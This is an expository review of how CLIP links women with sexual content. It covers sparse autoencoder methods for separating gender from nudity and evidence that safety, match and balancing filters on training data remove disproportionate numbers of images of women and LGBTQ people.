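The detector's high accuracy is less informative about gender. Its harmless prompts were captions of everyday photographs, and the researchers had removed every caption that contained a sensitive word. A head could separate these captions from pornographic prompts by responding to nudity, words about women's bodies, or both. Finding out which would require testing it on harmless prompts about women in swimwear or two men kissing.

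## Separating concepts with sparse autoencoders

An attention head can encode gender and age together, so removing it changes how CLIP handles both. Sparse autoencoder features are smaller units, each ideally representing one concept, such as "woman" or "swimwear". These features separate profession from gender better than CLIP's embedding does, as measured by Guimard and colleagues' disentanglement score. Several teams have used such features to reduce gender bias in CLIP, and one forum post describes an attempt to trace the sexual objectification of women with them.

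### How an autoencoder learns its features

An encoder calculates how active each feature is for an embedding $x$. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active features to approximate $x$:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Training sets the matrix $W$, the offsets $b$ and $c$, and the direction $d_j$ of each feature, usually with length one. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training needs no labels, because it only minimises

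$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first term is the error of the reconstruction $\hat x$. The second penalizes activation, so features that contribute little drop to zero. Many recent autoencoders use a fixed limit instead of a penalty. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ most active features, and a BatchTopK autoencoder applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated picture can use more features than a simple one.

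In an invented example with two dimensions, an autoencoder has three features: "woman" with the direction (1, 0), "swimwear" with (0, 1) and "woman in swimwear" with (0.8, 0.6). A photograph of a woman in a swimsuit has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder can reconstruct this embedding exactly with either "woman" at 0.8 and "swimwear" at 0.6, a total activation of 1.4, or "woman in swimwear" alone at 1. Training penalises total activation, so it favours the single feature.

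The general feature "woman" is then active for women in coats but not for women in swimsuits, a problem called absorption. An engineer who switched off "woman" to stop a filter from relying on gender would miss the photographs that the filter is most likely to delete. One remedy is a Matryoshka autoencoder, which Guimard and colleagues use. It also has to reconstruct each embedding from smaller sets of features, which encourages some of them to stay general. This should reduce absorption, but no one has measured how common the problem is for gender or nudity in CLIP.

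### How features get their names

The features of a trained autoencoder are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. The simplest way is to look at the images or sentences that activate a feature most. Another is to compare the feature's direction with the text embeddings of a list of words.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, set a feature inside the image encoder to a very high value and recorded which of 5,000 words CLIP then matched with the image. One feature pushed CLIP entirely towards "dragon", while another spread its effect over "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". Of 12,000 features they sampled from the last layer, 1,322 had a concentrated effect of this kind. The rest had little effect or affected many words at once.

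To find features for a concept chosen in advance, such as gender, researchers usually compare each feature's activity across labelled groups. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) found that this worked better than choosing the features whose activity best tracked CLIP's match with phrases such as "a photo of a male", which failed to find the relevant ones. *ClasSAE* (2026) links features to labelled classes during training, but this makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

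A feature's name describes the examples that someone looked at, and it may not fit others. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature that seemed to stand for "female" but also responded to a hairstyle. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tried to name features automatically from the outlines of objects in COCO photographs, naming a feature only if at least half of its activity fell on one category of object. More than nine in ten features went unnamed. They may still be meaningful, because COCO's categories leave out most textures and parts of objects. Anyone who names a feature "nudity" should check it on undressed men and on women in ordinary clothes before relying on the name.

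### Do the same features return after retraining?

If a feature reflects something in CLIP, a second autoencoder that starts from different random numbers should find it too. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this as part of their study of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a model that learns by predicting its input piece by piece. They used 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions. For SigLIP 2, they trained five autoencoders with $c=4{,}096$ features each. They then paired the features of any two autoencoders so that the paired directions were as similar as possible:

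$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is the partner of feature $i$ in the other autoencoder. A score of 1 would mean that both autoencoders had learned the same directions.

The average score was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 among the 512 features that accounted for about 99 per cent of all activation. The unstable features are the ones the autoencoder hardly uses. Changing the proportion of images to captions in the training data also left the most active features largely the same.

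This is reassuring for common concepts, but nudity may be rare in COCO, which consists of everyday photographs. An autoencoder trained on COCO may have no feature for nudity, or may learn a different one each time it is trained. An autoencoder meant for studying unsafe content needs enough unsafe examples in its own training data.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that nearly all features respond only to images or only to text, even though many of these features' directions have little to do with the difference between images and text. They explain this by the sparsity rule, which limits how many features can be active at once. If captions score slightly higher than images along some direction, the limit can leave the feature active only for captions. Pairs of features with similar directions, one active for a picture and the other for its caption, then connect images with text. A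 "nudity" feature found in captions is therefore probably not the one that responds to nude photographs, and an engineer may have to edit both.

Similar directions do not guarantee similar behaviour, since two features can point the same way and respond to different parts of an image. Li therefore compared what happens when someone removes them. He took features from inner layers of SigLIP and of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. For each feature, he subtracted its contribution and measured the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output. He then did the same with its partner from another autoencoder, which gave a change $\delta'$. The pair passes if

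$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25$$

where the sums run over the test images. A partner whose removal has the same effect at half the strength just passes.

In SigLIP, 41 per cent of 2,560 pairs passed. In DINOv2, 12 per cent passed for a middle layer and 70 per cent for a late layer with half as many features. These rates are far above chance, since no pair passed when Li matched features with an autoencoder whose directions stayed random. The missing features had not simply been split into parts, because allowing a weighted sum of all the second autoencoder's features to replace the partner raised the number of passes in SigLIP only from 1,057 to 1,104.

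The figures of 0.92 and 41 per cent are compatible because Papadimitriou and colleagues selected the most active features of the final embedding, whereas Li drew features at random from inner layers and applied a stricter test. Together, the results suggest that finding a rarely active feature with a single autoencoder is weak evidence that the feature belongs to the model. Researchers can use Li's test to check such a feature by training a second autoencoder and seeing whether removing the matching feature has the same effect. Li did not run this test on CLIP.

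### Editing a query one feature at a time

Guimard and colleagues' method, SEM (Sparse Embedding Modulation), changes the text embedding of a query and leaves the images alone. Its autoencoder learned its features from 8.5 million captions in about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. SEM edits a query such as "a photo of a doctor" in five steps:

1. Encode the query's embedding to get the activation $z_j$ of each feature.
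2. Give each feature a relevance score $r_j$, the share of 328 neutral sentences for which it is less active than for the query. The neutral sentences describe things such as puppies, skyscrapers and canyons.
3. Give each feature a bias score $s_j$. For "man", take the feature's median activation over 20 sentences about men. Calculate the share of neutral sentences it exceeds and the share of sentences about women it exceeds, and keep the smaller share. Do the same for "woman", then keep the larger of the two results.
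4. Change the activation to
$$z'_j=M_jz_j+(1-M_j)m_j,\qquad M_j=(1+r_j-s_j)^2$$
where $m_j$ is the feature's median activation over the neutral sentences.
5. Pass the new activations through the decoder to get the edited embedding.

The smaller share in step 3 prevents a feature for "person", which is active for both genders, from counting as biased. The multiplier $M_j$ can range from 0 to 4. These invented features show what it does:

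| Query and feature | $z_j$ | $m_j$ | Relevance | Bias | $M_j$ | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor", feature for hospitals | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| "Doctor", feature for men | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| "Mechanic", feature for men | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

For "doctor", SEM strengthens the hospital feature and weakens the feature for men. The last row shows a weakness in the formula. If CLIP associates mechanics with men so strongly that the feature for men counts as highly relevant, the feature's two scores cancel out and SEM leaves it unchanged. SEM may therefore have the least effect on the strongest stereotypes.

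Dropping relevance from the formula lowered the gender imbalance in one set of searches from 0.495 to 0.334 but raised it in another from 0.298 to 0.343. In ViT-B/16, it also cut accuracy for the worst-affected group of bird photographs from 43 to 8 per cent, so the relevance term protects information that CLIP needs.

The next table compares SEM with projection on searches such as "a photo of a criminal" in three collections of faces. The numbers are MaxSkew for gender, where 0 means an even split. Calibrated projection and the second version of SEM also use sentences written for each query (ten paraphrases, in SEM's case).

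| | FairFace, ViT-B/16 | FairFace, ViT-L/14 | UTKFace, ViT-B/16 | UTKFace, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-B/16 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.346 | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.185 | 0.555 | 0.536 |
| Projection | 0.521 | 0.164 | 0.387 | 0.220 | 0.382 | 0.355 |
| SEM | 0.277 | 0.298 | 0.320 | 0.201 | 0.496 | 0.481 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.596 | 0.206 | 0.457 | 0.201 | 0.408 | 0.266 |
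| SEM with paraphrases | 0.256 | 0.299 | 0.319 | 0.217 | 0.488 | 0.490 |

SEM does better than plain projection in three of the six columns and worse in the other three. But it is more predictable than projection, usually improving results a little and at worst making them slightly worse. On two older convolutional versions of CLIP, SEM did better than projection in all four tests on FairFace and UTKFace.

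SEM's results are stronger in classification. The table shows accuracy in the worst-affected group, in per cent, for hair colour in CelebA and for birds with misleading backgrounds:

| | Hair, ViT-B/16 | Hair, ViT-L/14 | Birds, ViT-B/16 | Birds, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.2 | 78.0 | 25.0 | 39.6 |
| Projection | 60.9 | 78.5 | 28.8 | 47.7 |
| SEM | 70.9 | 82.4 | 43.0 | 63.1 |
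| Calibrated projection | 61.9 | 81.4 | 37.1 | 48.2 |
| SEM with paraphrases | 71.8 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 68.4 |

The loss in accuracy is small. With paraphrases, overall accuracy on birds fell by two to three percentage points, and accuracy on hair colour rose in one model and fell in the other.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the sparse features. A third version of SEM uses paraphrases but no sentences about gender. When Guimard and colleagues left out its autoencoder and took the median of the paraphrases' ordinary embeddings, the results were much worse for hair colour in ViT-L/14 (55.8 against 74.5 per cent) but better for birds in ViT-B/16 (56.3 against 49.8 per cent). BendVLM, which adjusts each query using labelled photographs, improved searches more than either approach, bringing MaxSkew on FairFace down to 0.105 and 0.080 in the two models.

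An engineer could also use SEM to remove gender from a phrase used by a content filter, such as "a pornographic photo". But a feature that represents female nudity would score highly on both relevance and bias, so SEM would leave it unchanged.

### Masking features or projecting them out

Bărbălau and colleagues edit the images instead. The conventional way to remove gender with an autoencoder is masking, which sets the gender features to zero and uses the reconstruction in place of the original embedding. Their alternative, select-and-project, uses the autoencoder only to choose a direction. They find the features whose activity differs most between labelled photographs of women and men, and fit a linear classifier that predicts gender from them. Each feature $i$ has a row of encoder weights $e_i$, which determines which embeddings activate it. The method adds these rows up, weighted by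 the classifier's weights $w_i$, and projects the resulting direction $v$ out of every image embedding:

$$v=\sum_i w_ie_i$$

The encoder's weights suit this purpose. Before the sparsity rule applies, a feature's activation is $x\cdot e_i$ plus a constant, so the classifier's score is $x\cdot v$ plus a constant. Projecting out $v$ makes this score the same for every photograph, so the classifier can no longer tell women from men. Projecting out the decoder's directions, which describe what each feature adds to the reconstruction, does not guarantee this.

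Bărbălau and colleagues tested the edits on CelebA with an autoencoder trained on about 37 million images. The first column below shows how much the gender mix of search results differs from the collection's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is ideal). The second shows how well CLIP still recognises hair colour in the worst-affected group, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Edit | Gender imbalance | Recognition of hair colour |
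|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Masking | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projection with decoder weights | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Projection with encoder weights | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| The same, with interpolated weights | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Masking nearly halves the imbalance but leaves CLIP barely better than guessing in the worst group. Projection with encoder weights does better on both counts, but CLIP still loses much of its ability to recognise hair colour. Interpolating the encoder weights before projecting restores that ability but loses more than half of the fairness gain. The resulting imbalance of 0.079 is slightly worse than the 0.071 from ordinary projection, which needs no autoencoder. Bărbălau and colleagues claim a record for combining their method with BendVLM, which lowers the imbalance from 0.019 to 0.010.

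Among other negative findings, Bărbălau and colleagues list a systematic evaluation in which sparse autoencoders did worse than plain linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar data. This is particularly relevant to filters, because an interpretable feature for unsafe content may not be the best detector of it.

### Switching off random features

An and colleagues' method, DebiasLens, is a form of masking with a safeguard. They trained autoencoders on photographs of faces and looked for features active in at least 90 per cent of the pictures of one group but not of any other. They switched off the strongest such feature for each group and mixed the reconstruction with the original embedding:

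$$x'=\alpha\hat x+(1-\alpha)x$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, editing the image encoder of ViT-B/16 lowered MaxSkew for searches about occupations from 0.335 to 0.215. Editing the text encoder lowered it to 0.162.

The crucial control is to switch off random features instead. The table gives MaxSkew for the image encoder when the reconstruction replaces the embedding completely ($\alpha=1$):

| Features switched off | Gender bias | Age bias | Racial bias |
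|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.106 | 0.901 | 0.576 |
| Gender | 0.105 | 0.899 | 0.568 |
| Age | 0.092 | 0.727 | 0.630 |
| Race | 0.113 | 0.878 | 0.435 |

Editing age features reduces age bias, and editing race features reduces racial bias. Editing gender features reduces gender bias no more than editing random ones does, and editing age features reduces it slightly more. Gender bias in these searches was about 0.2 without any edit, so nearly all of the improvement comes from passing the embedding through the autoencoder. An and colleagues conclude that the targeted features selectively reduce their own bias, but their results for gender in the image encoder contradict this. In the text encoder, editing gender features affected gender bias and little else.

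The reconstruction can reduce bias simply by losing information. On ten easily distinguished kinds of object, CLIP's accuracy was 99.5 per cent with the original embeddings, 97.5 per cent with $\alpha=0.6$ and 59.1 per cent with $\alpha=1$. Training an autoencoder only on faces does little to make it preserve what distinguishes a church from a petrol pump. Li removes a feature by subtracting $z_jd_j$ from the original vector, which avoids this loss because it keeps everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

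### Removing hair colour from a gender classifier

Joseph and colleagues used sparse features to separate hair colour from gender in CLIP. When CLIP classifies celebrities as men or women, blond hair can cause errors because most blond people in CelebA are women. The researchers removed hair colour rather than gender, which the task needs. In each layer of ViT-B/32, they found the features that were more active for blond people than for others and set them to zero.

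Accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 77.78 to 81.11 per cent with the best layers, 7 and 8, and overall accuracy also rose slightly. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 720 photographs, 180 for each combination of gender and hair colour. In that case, six more photographs in the worst group would have been classified correctly, 146 instead of 140. This is a small gain, and it is the best result from twelve layers. The worst group's improvement in every layer is more convincing. Applying the same procedure to the encoder's ordinary coordinates changed almost nothing.

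When Joseph and colleagues accepted losses of up to four percentage points in the other groups, the worst group reached 86.67 per cent. On birds, the stricter procedure raised the worst group only from 22.43 to 24.61 per cent. They suggest that a background covers so much of the image that it mixes with other information early in the network, while hair colour stays separate for longer.

The experiment shows that CLIP uses hair colour to judge gender and that an engineer can weaken this influence without erasing CLIP's representation of gender. A filter could similarly suppress gender features when judging nudity. Whether that works depends on whether CLIP's features for nudity are separate from those for women's bodies.

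### Tracing sexual objectification

*Part 1: Enhancing Inner Alignment in CLIP Vision Transformers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies sparse autoencoders to the link between women and sexual content. It starts from Wolfe and colleagues' finding that CLIP associates partly clothed women less with emotion, and uses the same 280 SOBEM photographs of women in jumpers and bras. The plan was to find and switch off the features that respond to the bra pictures, then use heat maps to check whether CLIP still concentrated on the women's chests. This would be measured as the area shared by each heat map and a hand-drawn outline of the chest, divided by the total area the two cover.

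The post describes nine autoencoders, three sizes for each of the image encoder's last three layers. The preferred one, for layer 22, left 1.4 per cent of the variance unexplained, but it was trained on the same 280 photographs. If the model is the usual CLIP with 24 layers, the autoencoders had about 8,000 to 33,000 features, or at least 29 per photograph. The post mentions no separate test photographs, so the small error may partly reflect memorisation. Features learned from ten women in two outfits may also be specific to these photographs.

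For the preferred autoencoder, the post reports a highly significant difference between bra and jumper pictures ($p\approx10^{-9}$) and a "large effect size" of 0.516. This number appears to be the probability that a random activation from one set of pictures exceeds one from the other, so 0.5 would mean no difference and 0.516 means a tiny one. The post also reports a Cliff's delta of 0.032, which matches this reading because Cliff's delta equals twice that probability minus one. With 140 pictures in each group, a difference this small would give a p-value of about 0.6. The test must have counted thousands of features or activations as separate observations, which makes even a trivial difference statistically significant.

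A few features could still respond strongly to the bra even though the average difference is tiny, and the post identifies candidates. However, a feature that separates these two sets of pictures may represent a bra, bare skin or the absence of a black jumper rather than objectification.

The published results also include no heat maps, overlap scores or ablation of the candidate features, which could support a causal reading. In the only test on CLIP's output, inserting the whole autoencoder changed the match between pictures and emotion prompts by about 0.004 on average. This shows that the reconstruction is accurate, but not what effect any one feature has.

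If the planned ablation succeeded, it would show only that the features influence which parts of an image CLIP focuses on. To connect the features with objectification, the experiment would also have to show that removing them strengthens the match between the bra pictures and the women's emotions more than removing equally active random features does. To connect them with filtering, it would have to show that removing them moves harmless pictures of women away from the text "a pornographic photo" while pornography stays close to it. The author's LessWrong page had no second part as of February 2026.

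## What filtering the training data removes, and what it leaves

Developers can edit a trained model's attention heads or sparse features, or they can act earlier and change its training data. They use "filtering" for several operations. A safety filter deletes images that a classifier scores as unsafe. A match filter deletes pairs whose caption doesn't fit the image. Rebalancing deletes or reweights pairs so that, for example, women and men appear equally often. Safety and match filters can unintentionally change how often women and LGBTQ people appear in the data.

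### How a safety filter removes more women than men

A hypothetical dataset contains a million images of women, 4 per cent of them unsafe, and a million images of men, 1 per cent of them unsafe. A filter catches 90 per cent of the unsafe images in each group. It also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the harmless images of women and 1 per cent of the harmless images of men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
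| Unsafe images | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Unsafe images removed | 36,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmless images removed | 28,800 | 9,900 |
| All images removed | 64,800 | 18,900 |
| Images left | 935,200 | 981,100 |

The filter cuts the share of unsafe images from 2.5 to about 0.3 per cent. It also cuts women's share of the dataset from 50 to 48.8 per cent. If it had wrongly removed 1 per cent of the safe images of both women and men, women's share would still have fallen to 49.3 per cent, so more than half of the drop occurs because more of the unsafe images are of women than of men.

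The filter is three times as likely to delete a harmless picture of a woman as a harmless picture of a man. An engineer who checks only the deleted images could miss this, because 44 per cent of the deleted images of women are harmless, compared with 52 per cent of those of men, which makes the filter look harsher on men. A small change in the overall share can also hide a large loss of images from one setting. If 24,000 of the 28,800 harmless images deleted came from a group of 40,000 ordinary beach photographs, the filter would have deleted 60 per cent of that group.

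Real false-alarm rates can differ by far more than three to one. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three detectors on photographs that they assumed to be safe. One set came from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned images from the web, and the other from COCO. Each photograph showed only people with the same gender label. The table gives the share of photographs that each detector flagged:

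| Detector | Web images, women | Web images, men | COCO, women | COCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector (small network on CLIP embeddings) | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker (fixed concepts) | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional network trained on images from Kim's *NSFW Data Scraper* | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

LAION's detector wrongly flagged one of 11,685 photographs without people, so its errors are largely on photographs of people, mostly women. Using it to filter the web images in this test would reduce women's share from 36 to 32 per cent.

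The 18.5 per cent figure is uncertain. The audit counts every detection as a mistake, but some of the web images may really be sexual. The published rates also imply about 795 flagged web images, roughly 39 fewer than the published total of 834. Even if all the missing images showed men, the men's rate would be only 1.2 per cent. The sixfold gap on COCO's everyday photographs is better evidence of unequal treatment.

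Both detectors trained on labelled images flag women several times as often as men, perhaps because most of their unsafe examples show women. Stable Diffusion's checker, which was not trained this way, shows no gap on COCO and a modest one on the web images. At the checker's thresholds, CLIP's association of women with sexual content leads to little unequal treatment of ordinary photographs. The checker makes other mistakes, such as flagging sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

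Leu and colleagues also covered random parts of each image to see which parts raised the score. For LAION's detector, these were mainly women's faces. In one picture, the detector responded to a woman's face although the man beside her was showing much more skin. The detectors flagged few men, and many of those men looked feminine or gender-nonconforming to the researchers, who did not count them. If this pattern holds, such a filter would remove harmless pictures of people whose appearance doesn't fit their gender label.

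The same detector flagged 12.3 per cent of web images of people aged 15 to 29, compared with 3.5 per cent for those aged 30 to 64. The audit looked at age and gender separately, so part of this gap could arise because the younger group included a higher proportion of women. The researchers had no reliable set of unsafe images and saw ethical problems in collecting one, so they did not measure how many unsafe images each detector misses. A detector may therefore raise few false alarms only because it flags few images overall, including unsafe ones.

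### Repairing the balance with weights

OpenAI encountered the same problem when it built the image generator DALL·E 2. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes the filter and an attempted repair. The company trained its own classifiers for violent and sexual images and set the thresholds to catch nearly all of them, accepting many false alarms. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the dataset's hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images were harmless.

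OpenAI trained one version of an earlier generator, GLIDE, on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. The likely cause was that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and that of "man" by only 6 per cent. OpenAI suspected that this gap arose, as in the invented example, both because the data contained more sexualised images of women than of men and because the classifiers were biased.

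The repair gives some of the remaining images more influence on training. A separate classifier looks at an image $x$ and estimates whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, starting from equal odds. The image's weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

An image with an 80 per cent probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 4, as if it appeared in the dataset four times. In the invented example, 93.5 per cent of women's images and 98.1 per cent of men's survive the filter, or 95.8 per cent overall. A classifier that could recognise only gender would give women's images a weight of 95.8/93.5, or 1.025, and men's a weight of 0.977, so the two groups would count equally again.

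The classifier must not predict the filter's decisions too accurately. If it learned exactly which images the filter deletes, it would give every surviving image the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of a small CLIP model. It can correct for gender only because those embeddings contain information about gender, so removing that information to reduce bias would have prevented this correction.

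After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1 per cent of their original values. But reweighting cannot restore deleted pictures. If a filter removes most photographs of women at the beach, reweighting gives more influence to the remaining photographs of women, in offices and kitchens, and the generator is still trained on few pictures of women swimming. The method is also designed only to undo the filter's effect, so any bias in the original data remains.

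According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women, though the document gives no figures for the improvement. An early version of DALL·E 3 still occasionally produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, most noticeably of women. OpenAI dealt with these by running a classifier on the finished images.

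### When a filter checks only whether captions fit

A match filter relies on CLIP's associations, even though it does not look for unsafe content. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined the match filter in DataComp, a public benchmark for building image-text datasets. They took a sample of 12.8 million pairs that had already passed a safety filter and, as DataComp's makers had done, kept the 30 per cent whose image and caption had the highest cosine similarity according to CLIP.

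Captions containing "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity terms. The researchers plot the rates for individual terms but discuss only the overall pattern. Of the captions with "woman" or "women", 61 per cent passed. That is twice the average for the whole pool, where just over a third of the captions were in English, the language of CLIP's training data. Captions with a given term could therefore pass much less often than those with "woman" and still pass as often as the average caption.

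Hong and colleagues do not establish why CLIP rejects these captions. Websites that use the words may have poorer captions in general. Photographs also seldom show orientation or gender identity, so mentioning either may lower a caption's match with its image even when the caption is true. In that case, the filter would remove ordinary pictures of LGBTQ people even when working as designed, while pictures with rainbow flags would be more likely to pass. A model trained on the result would learn the words from a sample even less representative than the web.

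The match filter also removed images of women at a higher rate than images of men. In a sample of 100,000 images, commercial face-recognition software found about 11,000 with a single face. Women's share of these fell from 41 per cent before the filter to 38 per cent after it. Among under-20s, female faces were more common than male ones and passed the filter more often, while above 20 the reverse was true. The software's estimates of gender and age are imperfect, but a second method, which compared each face with photographs of people who had stated their own gender, also found a lower pass rate for women (25 per cent, against 28 per cent for men).

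Hong and colleagues looked for the caption words whose pass rate depended most on whether the caption also mentioned women or men. Captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned women, and those containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men. These words are the extremes of a long list, and some words appeared in only about a hundred captions, so a few of the differences may be due to chance. The pattern still makes sense, because a filter that ranks image-caption pairs by CLIP similarity favours pairs that match CLIP's associations. Newer models then learn from those pairs.

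Different kinds of text filter can affect mentions of women and men differently. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages and counted how many mentions of well-known people each removed. A list of offensive words removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. A filter that kept text resembling Wikipedia removed 12.7 per cent for women and 15.1 per cent for men. Most of the safety filters removed more mentions of women, while both quality filters removed more mentions of men. Developers have to measure each filter separately, because a safety filter's effect on mentions of women does not predict a quality filter's.

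### What balancing the data can fix

If filters skew the data, an obvious remedy is to balance it deliberately. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 models at Google DeepMind to find out how well this works. They distinguish representation bias, where one group appears more often, from association bias, where a group appears more often with a particular occupation. Their algorithm gives each image-text pair a probability $q$ of staying in the dataset. In the simplest case, $s$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, $y$ is 1 if the pair shows or mentions a pilot, and $q$ has to satisfy

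$$\left|\mathbb{E}\!\left[q\left(s-\tfrac12\right)\right]\right|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad \left|\mathbb{E}\!\left[q\left(s-\tfrac12\right)y\right]\right|\le\epsilon_D$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small tolerances. The first condition makes women and men about equally common, and the second does the same for female and male pilots. Suppose a collection has 400 women, 10 of them pilots, and 600 men, 50 of them pilots. Keeping all the women, 10 of the male pilots and 390 of the other men satisfies both conditions. In the real dataset the algorithm could keep 90 per cent of the pairs.

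Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias, but its timing mattered more for one than the other. To measure representation bias, the researchers tested whether CLIP matched ordinary ImageNet pictures more closely with "man" or "woman", when it should favor neither. The result depended mostly on the data used last, even if that was only the final tenth of training. A developer can therefore correct this bias in an existing model by briefly training it further on balanced data. Association bias depended on how long the model had trained on balanced data in total, regardless of when. A short correction at the end does little to reduce it, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

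A model can also pick up an association indirectly. CLIP might link pilots with men because a cockpit looks like a machine and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers therefore also tried to break the link between gender and a list of related items, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further but worsened the results for occupations, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

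The largest test used SigLIP, with and without balancing, on 10 billion examples. The models saw one photograph of a man and one of a woman and had to pick the person with a given occupation. The numbers are the gap between how often they chose the man and the woman, in percentage points, for the occupation with the largest gap:

| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
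| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, a gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender 69 per cent of the time, and balancing lowered this to 65 per cent. At least 70 per cent of the original gap remained in every test. This run included the related items, which had made association bias worse in the smaller experiments, so balancing only gender and occupation might have worked better. The automatic labels for gender and occupation also contain errors, and the algorithm can only balance what they capture.

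Balancing weakened an association without making the smaller models significantly worse at telling women from men, which a search engine needs to do. Those models became better at classifying objects but worse at finding the right caption for a picture, because balancing had removed many images of people. In the SigLIP run, on data with better-matched captions, both abilities improved slightly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who tested only occupations, conclude that balancing helps but is not enough by itself. The same conditions would work with $y$ marking sexual content. This would address the association that matters most for filters, provided the classifier that supplies the labels does not itself confuse women with sexual content.

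### Does a clean dataset make a safe model?

The harm that filtering does to women and LGBTQ people would be easier to justify if a model trained without unsafe images could not produce such images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. Other generators had produced most of the 7.9 million training images. The classifier LlavaGuard labelled the training images for nudity, sexual content, violence and six other categories. Each trained model then generated images for 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit unsafe content, and LlavaGuard classified the results.

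| Training data | Generated images judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| 9.6% labelled unsafe | 26.4% |
| 5% labelled unsafe | 25.5% |
| 1.2% labelled unsafe (the original data) | 20.6% |
| None labelled unsafe | 16.6% |
| Only images that four classifiers all judged safe | 13.6% |
| Real images from the web, none labelled unsafe | 23.1% |
| None labelled unsafe, then further training on safe images | 25.3% |

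Training on fewer unsafe images led models to generate fewer unsafe pictures, with no measurable effect on image quality. The proportion of unsafe images in the dataset mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images raised the rate of unsafe pictures to 20.6 per cent when the dataset had eight million images and to 26.2 per cent when it had one million. Harmless prompts produced unsafe pictures about 1 per cent of the time with every dataset, so filtering mainly limits people who deliberately ask for such pictures.

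Yet more than half of the problem remained after the filter had removed every image it could recognise as unsafe. Unsafe images that the filter missed are unlikely to explain this, because only 1 per cent of the images in the filtered set were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the generator combines harmless elements into unsafe images. For example, a model that has learned what people, knives and red liquid look like could combine them into a violent picture.

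Some of the remaining 16.6 per cent may be images that the classifier, LlavaGuard, wrongly flagged as unsafe. Early in training, when the pictures were still crude, it flagged about a third of the filtered model's output, and the rate halved as training went on. In a later experiment, the researchers noticed that distorted pictures triggered the classifier. A small generator that draws misshapen bodies could therefore seem less safe than it is. Three other classifiers gave rates from 9 to 19 per cent for the filtered model, but with all three, the rate rose with the share of unsafe training images.

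Developers usually train a finished generator further on a small set of attractive pictures, which can weaken the effect of filtering (last row of the table). When the filtered model was trained on about 3,000 such images, all judged safe by the four classifiers, its rate of unsafe output rose by 8.7 points. This removed most of its advantage over the unfiltered models as they were before such training. The unfiltered models also became less safe when trained this way, so the filtered model was still safer, but by a smaller margin. The rates may have risen because more realistic pictures are easier to recognise as unsafe. Whatever the cause, developers have to test safety again after each stage of training.

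The share of unsafe images in the training data had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content in the output, and no clear link to hate or self-harm. Filters therefore help most in the categories where the images they wrongly flag are mainly of women. The experiment covered unsafe output in general and was not designed to compare images of women and men.

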